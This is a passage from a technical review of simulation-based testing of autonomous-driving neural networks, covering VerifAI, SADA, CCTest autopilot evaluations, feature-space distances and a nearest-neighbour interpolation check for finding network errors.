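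In a second experiment, the Berkeley researchers trained a network to detect cows, using 800 pictures from a simulator made by the online school Udacity. The network was right on 95 per cent of 200 further pictures. They then varied the cow's sideways position by up to 4 metres either way, its rotation and the amount of red in the picture. The network failed in one corner of the space of these three parameters and at an isolated point elsewhere. When they tried the missed cows in the full simulation, most led to a collision.

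Adding missed cows to the training set did not solve the problem. The retrained networks reached about 92 per cent accuracy on validation data, but the vehicle still hit cows in the difficult positions. It hit them at a lower speed because the network detected them earlier. Seshia and colleagues also tried a training penalty that tolerates mistakes made with low confidence. At one setting, accuracy on the missed cows rose from 11 per cent without the tolerance to 89 per cent, but accuracy on the original test set fell from 69 per cent to 50. This is weak evidence for the method. The log loss, which measures how much confidence a network gives the right label, stayed close to 0.69 at every setting, which is the value for a network that always gives two labels equal confidence.

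### VerifAI and the semantic feature space

The Berkeley group then turned its approach into a software toolkit. In *VERIFAI*, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) call the space of scene descriptions an "abstract feature space (or semantic feature space)". A tester can build this space from ranges and lists. The description of one car might combine a two-dimensional range for its position with a one-dimensional range for its heading, and several such descriptions make up a street. The tester can instead write a short program in Scenic, a language for describing scenes with random elements, such as "another car 5 to 8 metres behind that".

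VerifAI then picks a point, runs the simulator and scores the result. Some of its search methods, such as the Halton sequence, ignore earlier results. Others use the outcome of each simulation to help choose the next one, as *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) explains. A guided search finds failures faster, but its points cluster around them, so the number of failures it finds does not show how common failures are in the whole space.

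In one of VerifAI's first tests, a car had to drive around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. VerifAI varied the positions and orientations of all objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the tested car's speed and reaction time. The tests showed that the network could not detect the cones in front of an orange vehicle, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. Nobody had to suspect orange in advance for the tests to reveal this failure, but they could do so only because someone had included colour among the parameters.

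The toolkit records failures in an *error table*, with one row for each failed scene and one column for each feature. For ordered features, such as distance, it looks for the directions in which the failures vary most. For unordered features, it lists the most frequent values. It can also pick the k most similar failures from the table for extra training, but it does not combine them with weights as some later methods do.

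The approach also works for systems without a camera. A network that balanced a pole on a moving cart had seemed reliable but failed in 38 of 1,000 randomly chosen settings of the cart's position and rotation and the pole's mass and length. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) applied VerifAI to a taxiing aircraft. It stresses that the failures found could easily occur in reality, unlike those produced by altering single pixels.

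### Learning where an agent fails

A table of failures is a list of points, and a tester may want to know the whole region they come from. Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020), in *SADA*, trained a second network to produce scenes from that region. They tested three kinds of agent:

| Agent | What the parameters describe | Score |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, an object detector | eight properties, including the distance and angles of the camera, the angles of the light and the object's colour | confidence in the right label |
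| A driver in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator | height and pitch of the camera, weather | average success over five routes |
| A racing drone | three to five points that define the course | share of gates passed |

An agent failed if its score was at most 0.3 for the detector, 0.6 for the driver or 0.7 for the drone.

The method, BBGAN, is a *generative adversarial network*, a pair of networks that train against each other. Hamdi and colleagues first chose random scenes, 20,000 for each type of object and 1,000 for each driving or flying task. They ran the agent on all of them and kept the 100 with the lowest scores. One network, the generator, then proposed new lists of parameters, while the other, the discriminator, learned to tell these proposals from the 100 failures. The generator improved until its proposals resembled the failures. In an extended version called boosting, the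 researchers added the generator's proposals to the original scenes, selected the lowest-scoring ones again and trained a new generator.

These networks are tiny, with two layers each, and running the agent takes almost all the time. One driving result took 15 minutes, so 1,000 would take 250 hours on a single simulator.

To compare methods, Hamdi and colleagues let each one propose new scenes and counted how many made the agent fail. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

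| Method | Detector, average of 12 classes | Driver, straight road | Drone, 3 points | Drone, 4 points | Drone, 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenes | 45.7 | 8 | 22 | 30 | 16 |
| Gaussian process | 45.3 | 100 | 74 | 94 | 44 |
| BBGAN | 74.5 | 100 | 42 | 94 | 86 |
| BBGAN with boosting | 80.5 | 100 | 86 | 98 | 92 |

The Gaussian process is the interesting rival here because it interpolates. It predicts a new scene's score from the scores of known scenes, giving more weight to those nearby. It did as well as boosted BBGAN with the driver's three parameters, both on a straight road and on the two harder driving tasks, but no better than choosing scenes at random with the detector's eight.

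Wide spacing between scenes may be part of the explanation. If 1,000 scenes are spread evenly over three features, neighbouring scenes differ by about 10 per cent of the range on each feature. With 20,000 scenes and eight features, they differ by 29 per cent. But the drone results do not follow a simple pattern, since the Gaussian process did better with four points than with three. In the detector experiment, the program also picked a random 3D model from the chosen class each time, so two scenes with identical parameters could show different trucks and get different scores.

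The detector had trouble with most objects when the camera looked down on them from the front or rear. The driver coped with changes in weather but not with slight changes in the height and pitch of its camera. It had trained only with the default camera position, so these failures lie outside its training data rather than between training cases.

The drone failed on courses with very sharp turns or closely spaced gates. The scoring rule is weak here because it counts every low score as a failure of the agent, even on a course that no drone could fly.

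### What makes two scenes neighbours

The Gaussian process, like every method that relies on nearby scenes, depends on how the features are scaled. A common choice is to rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1 and use Euclidean distance. This makes the full range of one feature count as much as the full range of any other, so the tester sets a feature's scale by choosing its range.

The emergency-brake experiment illustrates the effect. Suppose a tester wants to check a scene with a car 40 metres ahead and brightness 0.2, and has two known scenes with the car in the same lane. Scene A has a car at 60 metres and brightness 0.2. Scene B has a car at 40 metres and brightness 0.35. If the distance feature runs from 0 to 200 metres, as in the cube of pictures, the scaled distances are:

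- to A: 20/200 = 0.10
- to B: 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15

A is nearer. If the feature runs from 0 to 60 metres, as the starting distances in the braking simulation did, the distance to A becomes 20/60 = 0.33 and B is nearer, even though the three scenes haven't changed.

Either range can be justified. A difference of 20 metres can determine whether the vehicle stops in time or crashes, which favours the shorter range, but the difference in brightness may affect a detector more. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia suggest measuring along which axis a change is most likely to alter the network's output. A tester could then stretch the sensitive features, so that a small change in them counts as a large distance. However, the same scale may not suit the whole space, because brightness could matter a great deal at dusk and hardly at all at noon.

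The range also determines how densely the tester covers the scenes that matter. The brake depended on the network only beyond 30 metres, and no drive started more than 60 metres from the other car. If the feature runs to 200 metres, the band from 30 to 60 metres is 15 per cent of the range, so only about 150 of 1,000 evenly spread pictures fall into it.

The rule for combining the feature differences can also change which known scene is nearest. Suppose one known scene differs from the new one by 0.1 on each of three features, and another differs by 0.15 on a single feature. Their Euclidean distances from the new scene are 0.17 and 0.15, so the second is nearer. If the distance is instead the largest difference on any one feature, the values are 0.1 and 0.15, and the first is nearer. Euclidean distance lets small differences add up, which makes sense if together they make the scene harder,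 as a bit of rain, a bit of dusk and a slight bend might.

Some features can't be compared or averaged like ordinary numbers. The weather settings in CARLA include "clear noon", "clear sunset" and "cloudy after rain". Numbering them 1, 2 and 3 would make a clear sunset the average of the other two. It is safer to treat two weather settings as either equal or different and never average them. Angles have an order but wrap around. Two cameras at 350 and 10 degrees are 20 degrees apart, but subtracting the numbers gives 340, and averaging them gives 180, a view from the opposite side.

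Scenes that are close in parameters are not necessarily close in pixels, either. Hamdi and colleagues compared four scenes proposed by BBGAN with their nearest neighbours among the scenes used to train it. The aeroplane scene was the farthest from its neighbour in parameters, at 0.81, but the closest in pixels, at 99. The truck scene was slightly closer in parameters, at 0.76, but almost four times as far in pixels, at 378. Instead of setting the scales by hand, a tester can try to learn a suitable neighbourhood from driving records.

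### Safe at 7.5 metres and at 12.5 metres

The check assumes that what happens at two nearby scenes is evidence of what happens at the scene between them, however the tester defines neighbours. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, tested this assumption in CARLA on four openly available autopilots, all of which use neural networks to turn sensor data into driving decisions. In their method, critical configuration testing (CCTest), the tester places a few vehicles at chosen distances in a difficult situation and changes one distance at a time.

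In the merging test, the autopilot's car has to join a main road. Another car is approaching on that road, and a parked car stands farther along it. Joining is safe if the approaching car is at least

B(v) + v · t

metres away, where v is the speed limit, t is the time the tested car needs to merge, and B(v) is the distance the approaching car needs to brake from speed v. The tested car always starts with enough room to stop before the junction. A safe choice therefore exists in every test, and a crash is the fault of an autopilot. This avoids the problem with SADA's impossible racecourses.

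An autopilot called MILE, whose network sets the steering and acceleration directly, gave a very regular result. The table shows its behaviour as the distance of the approaching car varies, with the parked car 40 metres or more beyond the junction:

| Start of the tested car | Waits safely | Crashes | Merges safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| From rest | 0, 3.6, 5 and 7.5 m | 10 m | 12.5, 15, 20 and 22.9 m |
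| At 4 metres per second | 0, 5 and 6.7 m | 7.5 m | 10, 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 m |

Li and colleagues tried each of these distances with 13 positions of the parked car and ran every configuration five times. From rest, all 65 runs at 10 metres ended in a crash, and all runs at the other distances were safe.

Ten metres is halfway between 7.5 and 12.5. If a tester records only "safe" or "crash", both neighbours are labelled "safe", and the rule for labels predicts that the case between them is safe too. That prediction is wrong every time. The car was safe at 7.5 metres because it waited and at 12.5 metres because it merged, and no mixture of waiting and merging is safe. A tester who also records the manoeuvre can see that the car behaved differently in the two cases and that the interval between them needs more testing. CCTest automatically adds tests wherever the behaviour switches from waiting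 to merging.

InterFuser, another of the autopilots, behaved less regularly near its switching point. From rest, it waited at 10 metres and mostly merged safely from 12.5 metres. At 11.3 metres, repeated runs had different outcomes. For one position of the parked car, five runs of the same configuration included waiting, a safe merge and crashes. This is partly because CARLA's camera images vary slightly from run to run, even when the scene is the same. A single run near such a boundary may therefore be a poor predictor of the next one.

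A change of manoeuvre doesn't explain all the crashes. In most tests of Transfuser, a third autopilot, the position of the parked car hardly mattered. But when the tested car started at 4 metres per second and the approaching car was 10, 15 or 20 metres away, all five runs with the parked car at 440 metres ended in a crash. With the parked car at 400 or 480 metres, Transfuser merged safely each time.

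Transfuser's top speed is 4 metres per second, so it would need almost two minutes to cover 440 metres. A car so far ahead seems unlikely to cause a crash at the junction. Perhaps something else in the scene changed along with the parked car's position.

This result also shows that too coarse a scale can hide a failure. Li and colleagues moved the approaching car in steps of a few metres but the parked car in steps of 40 metres, which is sensible if the parked car's exact position matters little. With steps of 80 metres, starting at 0, they would have missed the failure.

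Some failures lie outside the range of the safe cases, so combining safe neighbours cannot reach them. At a junction with a yield sign, MILE, starting from rest, was safe only if the approaching car was at least 30 metres away. At 5 to 25 metres, it entered the junction while the other car was in it, and at 2.5 metres it crashed. A tester who included one neighbour from each side of the boundary between safe and unsafe distances would at least have had a known failure among them.

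### Features that nobody put on the list

Testing in a feature space can miss faults that depend on a feature not on the list, because that feature never varies. Li and colleagues found an example in their own tests of behaviour at traffic lights, which all began as the light turned from green to yellow. InterFuser passed every test that started at 4 metres per second, and from rest it failed only when the parked car was within 3 metres of the junction. MILE passed all but one of the tests that started at 4 metres per second. On closer inspection, both autopilots turned out to drive through red lights. No run began with a red light, so a driver that ignored the lights could pass almost all the tests. They note that ordinary traffic scenarios would have revealed the fault.

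Adding more features soon leaves scenes without near neighbours. Hamdi and colleagues restricted the CARLA driver to three parameters because the simulations took so long.

A tester can detect with less work that the list is missing a feature by fixing the listed features, varying everything else at random and repeating the run. If the outcome changes, the network responds to something that is not on the list. The detector experiment in *SADA* did part of this by choosing a different 3D model each time, but it averaged over the models instead of looking for the ones that changed the outcome. In the emergency-brake experiment, a tester could have replaced the desert with a forest or a city. This procedure does not identify the missing feature, and it works only for things the simulator can vary.

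### Simulated pictures and real roads

Even with a complete list of parameters, the network receives a rendered image, so it may fail because of the rendering rather than the situation. In *SADA*, the detector failed on more than half of even the randomly chosen truck scenes. Some of the views were unusual, but the trucks also had a semi-metallic surface and stood in a computer-generated street, and the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the failures.

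To check whether the failures also occur in real pictures, Hamdi and colleagues photographed toy models with a phone, placing the camera and a desk lamp at the angles BBGAN had found. In the example they show, the detector gave a photograph of a toy car the same wrong label as the simulated image. This rules out the simulator's rendering as the only cause in that case, but a toy on a desk is still very different from a car on a street.

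The behaviour of simulated vehicles can be unrealistic too. CARLA's public benchmark, the Leaderboard, includes a scenario in which another vehicle drives at up to 198 kilometres per hour to create a dangerous situation. Li and colleagues avoid such speeds, but the autopilots they tested have top speeds of only 14 to 23 kilometres per hour, and they warn that faults might appear only at higher speeds. The emergency brake was also simple, and Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia point out that real vehicles combine data from several sensors, which adds many more dimensions to the search.

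Failures found in simulation are easier to confirm in reality than successes. A tester who finds a simulated crash can recreate that scene on a test track, or with a toy car and a lamp, and see whether the network fails there too. Confirming the successes would mean checking every scene the network handled correctly, because any of them might look different enough in reality to make it fail.

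## Combining the k nearest training cases to find discrepancies

A tester using a simulator has to decide which scenes to draw and what the network should output on them. The k nearest training cases help with both decisions. The tester combines their features using a set of weights to get a new scene, then combines their correct answers using the same weights to get an expected output.

### The procedure

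The tester needs a renderer and a set of training cases with known features, each with a number as its correct answer. In full, the check outlined earlier runs as follows:

1. Pick a target in the feature space, for example a point in the middle of a gap.
2. Find the k training cases nearest to the target. Call their features z₁ to zₖ and their correct answers y₁ to yₖ. Run the network on these cases and continue only if its outputs are close to the correct answers.
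3. Choose weights w₁ to wₖ that are not negative, sum to one and bring the weighted average of the features to the target.
4. Compute the new features z = w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ and the expected answer ŷ = w₁y₁ + … + wₖyₖ.
5. Render the scene with features z and run the network on it. Call the output N(z).
6. Flag the scene if |N(z) − ŷ| is greater than a threshold τ.

The test run in step 2 takes little effort and prevents confusion later. If the network is already wrong on one of the neighbours, a wrong output between them may come from the same fault, which the tester could have found without building a new scene.

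### A worked example

Suppose a network sets the braking of a car from a few successive camera pictures. (A single picture would not show how fast the car ahead is getting closer.) The features are the gap d to the car ahead and the closing speed v, which is the speed at which the gap shrinks. If the car ahead keeps a steady speed and the braking is constant, the closing speed reaches zero just as the gap does when the braking is

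v² / (2d)

Three training cases surround a gap in the data:

| Scene | Gap | Closing speed | Braking needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 m | 10 m/s | 2.5 m/s² | 0.5 |
| B | 40 m | 10 m/s | 1.25 m/s² | 0.25 |
| C | 20 m | 14 m/s | 4.9 m/s² | 0.25 |

The weights give a gap of 0.5 · 20 + 0.25 · 40 + 0.25 · 20 = 25 metres, a closing speed of 11 metres per second and an expected braking of 2.79 m/s². The tester renders this scene and runs the network on it.

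If the output is 0.4, it differs from the expected answer by 2.39, and the tester flags the scene. With so little braking, the car would hit the one ahead at a closing speed of about 10 metres per second. If the output is 2.5, the difference is only 0.29, and the tester does not flag the scene.

But this scene needs braking of 11² / 50 = 2.42, so the expected answer is too high by 0.37. With a threshold of 0.3, the tester would flag a network that correctly output 2.42 and pass one that output 2.5. The threshold therefore has to exceed the interpolation error.

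Let e be the largest interpolation error in the region. A perfect network never differs from the expected answer by more than e, so a threshold of e produces no false alarms for it. If some error in the network is acceptable, the tester adds that tolerance to e. A discrepancy larger than e also proves that the network's output is wrong by at least the difference between the two. In the triangle between A, B and C, the interpolation error is largest at a gap of 28 metres and a closing speed of 12.3 metres per second, where it reaches 0.69. An output in the triangle that differs from the expected answer by 2.39 must therefore be wrong by at least 1.70.

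A threshold of 0.7 is safe for the whole triangle but loose. At 25 metres and 11 metres per second, a network that output 2.1 would pass, even though the car would hit the one ahead at 4 metres per second.

The best solution is to use closer neighbours. If each of the three cases were half as far from the new scene, with the same weights, the expected answer would be 2.52 and the interpolation error would fall from 0.37 to 0.10. The tester could then lower the threshold enough to catch the output of 2.1.

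The true function, v²/(2d), is either straight or curves upward along any straight line between two scenes, so the weighted average is never below the true value. An output at or above that average is therefore always enough to stop in time, although braking too hard can also be dangerous.

### Setting the threshold without a formula

A tester who has a formula for the right answer can compare the network with it directly, without using the neighbours. Checking against neighbours is useful when correct answers are hard to obtain, for instance because they come from human drivers or long simulations. The tester then has to estimate the interpolation error as well.

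*Error Distribution Smoothing* (2025), a paper on learning from unevenly distributed data, bounds the error using the greatest curvature of the true function and the size of the *simplex* around the new point. A simplex is the simplest shape that can enclose a point. It has n + 1 corners for n features, so it is a triangle for two features and a tetrahedron for three.

Chang, Gillette and Maulik (2024), in *Leveraging Interpolation Models and Error Bounds for Verifiable Scientific Machine Learning*, give an explicit version. If r is the distance from the new point to its nearest corner and s is the longest side that starts at this corner, the error is at most

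(γ/2) r² + (√n γ s² / 2σ) r

Here γ limits how fast the slopes of the true function can change, and σ measures the simplex's thickness, which is small when the simplex is nearly flat. Halving all distances in the simplex reduces the bound to a quarter of its value, which is close to what happened with the braking scenes.

This bound is far too cautious to use as a threshold. For the 25-metre scene, it is about 23 m/s² if one metre per second counts as much as one metre, because the triangle is then long and thin. Counting one metre per second as five metres makes the two sides that meet at A equally long and lowers the bound to 3.2 m/s². The actual error is 0.37 m/s² either way, since rescaling the features doesn't change the weights. Chang and colleagues call such bounds overly pessimistic for real problems. They replace γ with an estimate from the answers at the corners and σ with an average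 over all directions. The actual error can exceed the resulting estimate, but they found the estimate more useful than the strict bound for predicting the error.

With plenty of training cases, the tester can measure the interpolation error directly, without using the network. They hide one case, predict its answer from its neighbours, compare the prediction with the known answer, and repeat this for every case. If 99 per cent of the errors are below 0.6, a threshold of 0.6 should flag a perfect network in about 1 per cent of scenes.

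This estimate is less reliable in the gaps the tester wants to check, because neighbours there are farther apart than usual and the interpolation is worse. The tester could do better by grouping the errors by the distance between neighbours and setting a separate threshold for each group. Cases at the edge of the data have no neighbours on the far side, so they can't contribute to the estimate.

### Choosing the neighbours and the weights

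With n features, n + 1 neighbours are just enough. In the braking example, the weights of B and C follow from the two features:

20 + 20w_B = 25 and 10 + 4w_C = 11

The weights are 0.5 for A and 0.25 for each of the other two scenes. This is the only solution unless the three scenes lie on one line. With two neighbours, the tester could reach only the points on the line between them.

The nearest cases do not always surround the target. Suppose the gap is the only feature, the known cases are at 20, 22, 24 and 40 metres, and the target is at 26. The two nearest cases are at 22 and 24 metres, and no weighted average of those gives 26. The tester has to use the cases at 24 and 40 metres, even though the one at 40 is the farthest from the target.

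A *Delaunay triangulation* makes this choice systematically. It divides the convex hull of the known cases into simplices whose corners are known cases, so that the sphere through the corners of each simplex has no other case inside it. The weights come from the simplex that contains the target. With many features, the complete triangulation is far too large to compute. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018), a study of prediction rules that fit their training data exactly, points out that finding just the simplex around a given point is much easier and reduces to linear programs. If the target lies outside the hull, the software that Chang and colleagues use moves it to the nearest point of the hull. The distance moved is a useful warning, because the error can become extremely large far from the data.

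Simulated scenes often lie on a regular grid, and then the triangulation is not unique. If the example gains a fourth scene D, with a gap of 40 metres, a closing speed of 14 metres per second and a required braking of 2.45 m/s², the four scenes form a rectangle. Its centre, at 30 metres and 12 metres per second, is halfway between A and D, which gives an expected answer of 2.48, and also halfway between B and C, which gives 3.08. The true value is 2.40. With four neighbours and two features, infinitely many sets of weights describe this same point, and together they produce every answer from 2.48 to 3.08. A tester can compute the smallest and largest expected answers for a point and treat a wide range as a sign that the interpolation is unreliable there. Here the range is 0.6 wide, so at least one end must be wrong by 0.3 or more.

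The weights must not be negative, even if negative weights would reproduce the target well. With weights of 2 for A and −1 for B, the combined scene has a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a gap of zero, so the cars are already touching, yet the expected answer is a moderate 3.75 m/s². Vincent and Bengio (2001) describe the general problem in *K-Local Hyperplane and Convex Distance Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*. Once there are more neighbours than input dimensions, weights that only have to sum to one can produce any pattern, including nonsensical ones. Also requiring the weights to be non-negative keeps the combination inside the convex hull of the neighbours.

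Using more neighbours than necessary can also make the prediction worse, because the additional ones are farther away. Schneider (2023), in *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors*, averaged an image network's output on a picture with its outputs on the k most similar training pictures. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, an older network called VGG13 classified 50.5 per cent of test pictures correctly without neighbours, 52.7 per cent with one neighbour and 51.9 per cent with eight. Schneider attributes the drop to sparse data, which makes additional neighbours more likely to belong to another class. The differences are small, and the experiment aimed to improve predictions, but the same sparsity affects a tester.

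### Earlier methods that build new inputs

The idea of checking a network against a mixture of neighbouring answers grew out of methods for training and prediction. Kawabata (1991), in *Generalization Effects of K-Neighbor Interpolation Training*, observes that a network may be accurate at two training cases but inaccurate on the line between them. His method draws a straight line from each training input to each of its k nearest neighbours, and trains the network to map that line to the straight line between the corresponding correct outputs. In simulations, this improved vowel recognition with a small speech database.

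This uses the discrepancy check as a training goal. A network trained this way will tend to pass the check, but it will also have learned the interpolation's errors. If the braking network had been trained on the line between B and C, it would output a value close to 3.08 at 30 metres and 12 metres per second, although the correct value is 2.40. A tester would need a different reference to notice the error.

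Kawabata mixes the network's inputs directly, which would not work for pictures because averaging pixels produces double exposures. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Dataset Augmentation in Feature Space*, mix learned features instead. They trained an autoencoder, compressed each case to a list of numbers c, and found its nearest neighbours with the same label. For a case j and a neighbour k, the new list is

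c′ = c_j + λ(c_k − c_j)

with λ = 0.5, the midpoint. The decoder can turn c′ back into an input. When they tried this on sine waves and varied λ from 0 to 1, the decoded curves were themselves wave-like and passed smoothly from one original to the other. Averaging the waves point by point would not have worked, since two waves of opposite phase cancel out to a flat line.

DeVries and Taylor wanted additional training data, but midpoints worked poorly for that purpose. On recordings of spoken Arabic digits, the test error of a small network rose from 1.36 to 1.57 per cent with midpoints between neighbours, and to 1.82 per cent with midpoints between random cases of the same class. Adding points beyond a case, on the side away from its neighbour, reduced the error to 0.74 per cent. DeVries and Taylor suspect that midpoints are too similar to existing cases to teach the network much.

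Midpoints can still be good test cases, because a test case needs a trustworthy expected answer and closeness to known cases helps with that. The decoder is a greater worry for a tester. DeVries and Taylor trained a network on the central parts of CIFAR-10 pictures and got a test error of 11.3 per cent. The error was 18.5 per cent when they passed the pictures through the autoencoder beforehand, which they attribute to a loss of detail.

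A tester can check whether the decoder is causing failures by passing the neighbours through the encoder and decoder before mixing them. If the network is right on the original pictures but wrong on the reconstructed ones, the decoder causes the failures, and a discrepancy found between the neighbours is not evidence of how the network behaves in the gap between them.

### Earlier methods that only compare

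Other methods combine neighbours without producing an input. Vincent and Bengio assign a handwritten digit to a class by looking for its k nearest neighbours within each class. For each set of neighbours, they compute the distance from the digit x to the convex hull, which is the smallest value of

‖x − (w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ)‖

over all non-negative weights that sum to one. The digit belongs to the class with the nearest hull. This amounts to filling the gaps between the training digits with imaginary ones, though the method never draws them. On MNIST, the error was 1.46 per cent, compared with 2.95 per cent for ordinary nearest neighbours. The hull contains double exposures too, but the method only needs the distance to the hull and never has to recognise anything in it.

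DeepNNK, a method from 2020, applies neighbour combinations to the inside of a neural network. *Model selection and explainability in neural networks using a polytope interpolation framework* (2021) is its conference version. Bonet, Ortega and colleagues (2021), in *Channel-Wise Early Stopping without a Validation Set via NNK Polytope Interpolation*, explain how it works. It removes the final layer of a trained classifier and represents each case x by the numbers h(x) from the layer before. The similarity of two cases is

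K(x, x′) = exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for very different ones (σ sets how fast it falls). Starting from the k nearest training cases, DeepNNK looks for non-negative weights θ that minimise

1 − 2 Σᵢ θᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ θᵢ θⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first sum favours neighbours similar to x, and the double sum penalises neighbours that are similar to each other. Dividing the weights by their total makes them sum to one, and the prediction is the weighted average of the neighbours' labels.

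For example, if σ = 1 and x is at 0 on a line with neighbours at 1 and 2, the best weights are 0.61 and 0. The neighbour at 2 drops out because it lies behind the one at 1 and adds nothing. If the farther neighbour is at −2 instead, both keep a positive weight, and after division the weights are 0.82 and 0.18. The method therefore selects neighbours on different sides of a case and discards redundant ones, which would explain why Bonet and colleagues found the results very robust to the choice of k.

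These weights are not suitable for the discrepancy check because they place the combined point almost halfway between x, at 0, and the neighbour at 1. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 would place it exactly at x. A tester can still use the method to select neighbours, but should then either recompute the weights or render the scene at the combined point.

DeepNNK also gives a discrepancy score for the whole network. It hides each training case in turn, predicts its label from its neighbours and compares the prediction with the correct label. The average error over all N cases is

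R = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

where ℓ measures how far the predicted label ŷᵢ is from the correct one. A high score means that the network's features put cases with different labels close together. According to Bonet and colleagues, the score can indicate performance on new data better than the ordinary error on the training data, but it is less accurate than testing on separate data. They blame this partly on the large number of features. Another likely reason is that the network learned its features from all the cases, including the one the score pretends to hide.

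Bonet and colleagues therefore compute a separate score for each channel, the part of the feature list that comes from one of the network's filters. They stop training a channel when its score no longer improves. On CIFAR-10 pictures of planes and ships, this took fewer training steps than either stopping with separate validation data or using DeepNNK on all the features together, and test performance was comparable to both.

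Two related methods use neighbours to judge a single prediction. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) finds the nearest training cases at every layer of a network and computes the credibility of the network's output from the number of cases whose labels contradict it. On inputs from unknown classes and on distorted pictures, credibility was below 10 per cent, while an ordinary network gave values of 20 to 50 per cent. In Schneider's method, the neighbours changed only about 1 per cent of predictions on ImageNet, mainly for pictures whose nearest neighbours were relatively far away. Such pictures would be natural targets for a tester looking for gaps.

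| Method | What it combines | New input? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kawabata | a case and each of its k neighbours | yes, on the lines between inputs | training |
| Vincent and Bengio | k neighbours from each class | no | classifying a real case by its distance to a hull |
| DeVries and Taylor | pairs of neighbours with the same label | optional, with a decoder | training |
| DeepNNK | labels of neighbours | no | comparison with the case's own label |
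| Papernot and McDaniel | labels of neighbours at every layer | no | credibility of a prediction |
| Schneider | network outputs on neighbours | no | adjusting a prediction |

The methods that build new inputs use them for training, and the methods that look for disagreement do so on existing cases. The discrepancy check builds a new input, as the first group does, and looks for disagreement on it, as the second does.

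### When the average is the wrong answer

The check relies on the right answer varying smoothly between the neighbours. This holds for braking as long as the gap isn't close to zero, but not for steering around an obstacle. Suppose that in one training case a box lies half a metre left of the car's path and the right answer is to steer 10 degrees to the right. In another, the box lies half a metre to the right and the right answer is to steer 10 degrees to the left. If the new scene has the box straight ahead and the two cases get equal weights, the expected answer is to steer straight ahead, so the tester would flag a network that avoids the box and pass one that hits it.

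The remedy is to record the manoeuvre with each answer and combine only neighbours that share it, just as the autopilot that waited at one distance and merged at another needed separate treatment. The region between the two manoeuvres then has no expected answer, so the tester must use a rule about the outcome there, such as a minimum distance from the box, and accept either direction.

The manoeuvres may not have been recorded, and a large difference between the neighbours' answers does not prove that there is a jump. Scenes B and C need very different braking, yet the function between them is smooth. One more correct answer, halfway between two neighbours, helps to distinguish a jump from a smooth change. Between A and C, the braking rises from 2.5 to 4.9 and is 3.6 in the middle, so each half of the interval accounts for roughly half of the change. With the box straight ahead, the correct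 answer is 10 degrees to one side or the other, so one half of the interval has no change and the other has the full 20 degrees. If the change stays this concentrated when the tester halves the interval again, averaging across it is unsafe.

Categorical features cause a different problem. If they are numbered, as CARLA's weather settings are, one category can be the average of two others. Storing each category as a separate yes-or-no feature avoids this, but combining cases can then produce a scene with half a pedestrian and half a lorry, which no renderer can draw. The tester should therefore combine only cases that agree on every category.

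This rule makes interpolation less accurate because it splits the data. Suppose there are 10,000 cases with three numerical features, five kinds of weather and four kinds of object. The categories divide the cases into 20 groups of 500 on average. The typical spacing between cases is 13 per cent of each feature's range within a group, compared with 5 per cent for the whole set. The interpolation error grows with the square of the spacing, so it becomes about seven times as large.

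The answers can also be categories. If two neighbours with weights of 0.5 and 0.25 are ships and a third with a weight of 0.25 is a plane, the weighted average gives "ship" a score of 0.75. This score is the weighted share of neighbours that are ships, and it need not equal the probability that a picture between them shows a ship. DeVries and Taylor avoid this problem by pairing only cases with the same label, and a tester can do the same. The check then covers only the inside of each class, so checking the borders between classes requires other methods.

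A combination can also describe a scene that cannot exist. If another car is to the left of a traffic island in one case and to the right of it in the other, the average puts the car on the island, perhaps inside a lamp post. Before rendering, the tester can check the scene against simple rules, such as that solid objects must not overlap and cars must be on a road. If the scene breaks a rule, the tester can discard it or move the car to the nearest free place. After a move, the old weights no longer describe the scene, so the tester has to compute new ones before using the expected answer.

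Some impossible scenes are harder to spot because the features depend on each other. If the feature list contains both speed and stopping distance, averaging a slow car and a fast one gives a car whose stopping distance is too long for its speed. Mixing only the independent features and calculating the others from the result is safer. In a learned feature space, no one can write down how the features depend on each other. A partial substitute is to encode the decoded picture again and reject it if the new features are far from z, although a picture can pass this test and still make no sense to a person.

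### Joining the parts

A brief search found no published experiment that uses simulator features to find the k nearest training cases, combines their correct answers, and checks a network's output against the result. The Berkeley brake experiment was similar, but Dreossi and colleagues interpolated between the network's own outputs on test scenes, so they measured how predictable the network was, not whether it was right.

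*Paracosm* (2019), which presents a language and tool for testing self-driving systems in simulated worlds, compares the simulator parameters of test scenes with those of the training set. The network found 89 per cent of what it should have found in an example where all the parameter values also occurred in the training set, and 9 per cent in one where none did. In these two examples, the parameters appear to be a useful guide to where the network will fail, but the comparison only separates familiar values from unfamiliar ones. It does not compute a weighted combination of neighbouring training cases or use them to derive an expected answer.

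The missing experiment would not be hard to set up. A researcher could train a braking network on simulated scenes with one region deliberately left out, then use the formula v²/(2d) to count how many of the flagged scenes are real errors. Comparing this count with one from the same number of randomly chosen scenes, each with an expected answer from its neighbours, would show whether aiming at the gaps finds more errors. The researcher could then judge the same scenes again with the formula to see how many missed errors and false alarms result from using interpolated answers.

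## Recorded driving scenarios: predicting failure from tested neighbours

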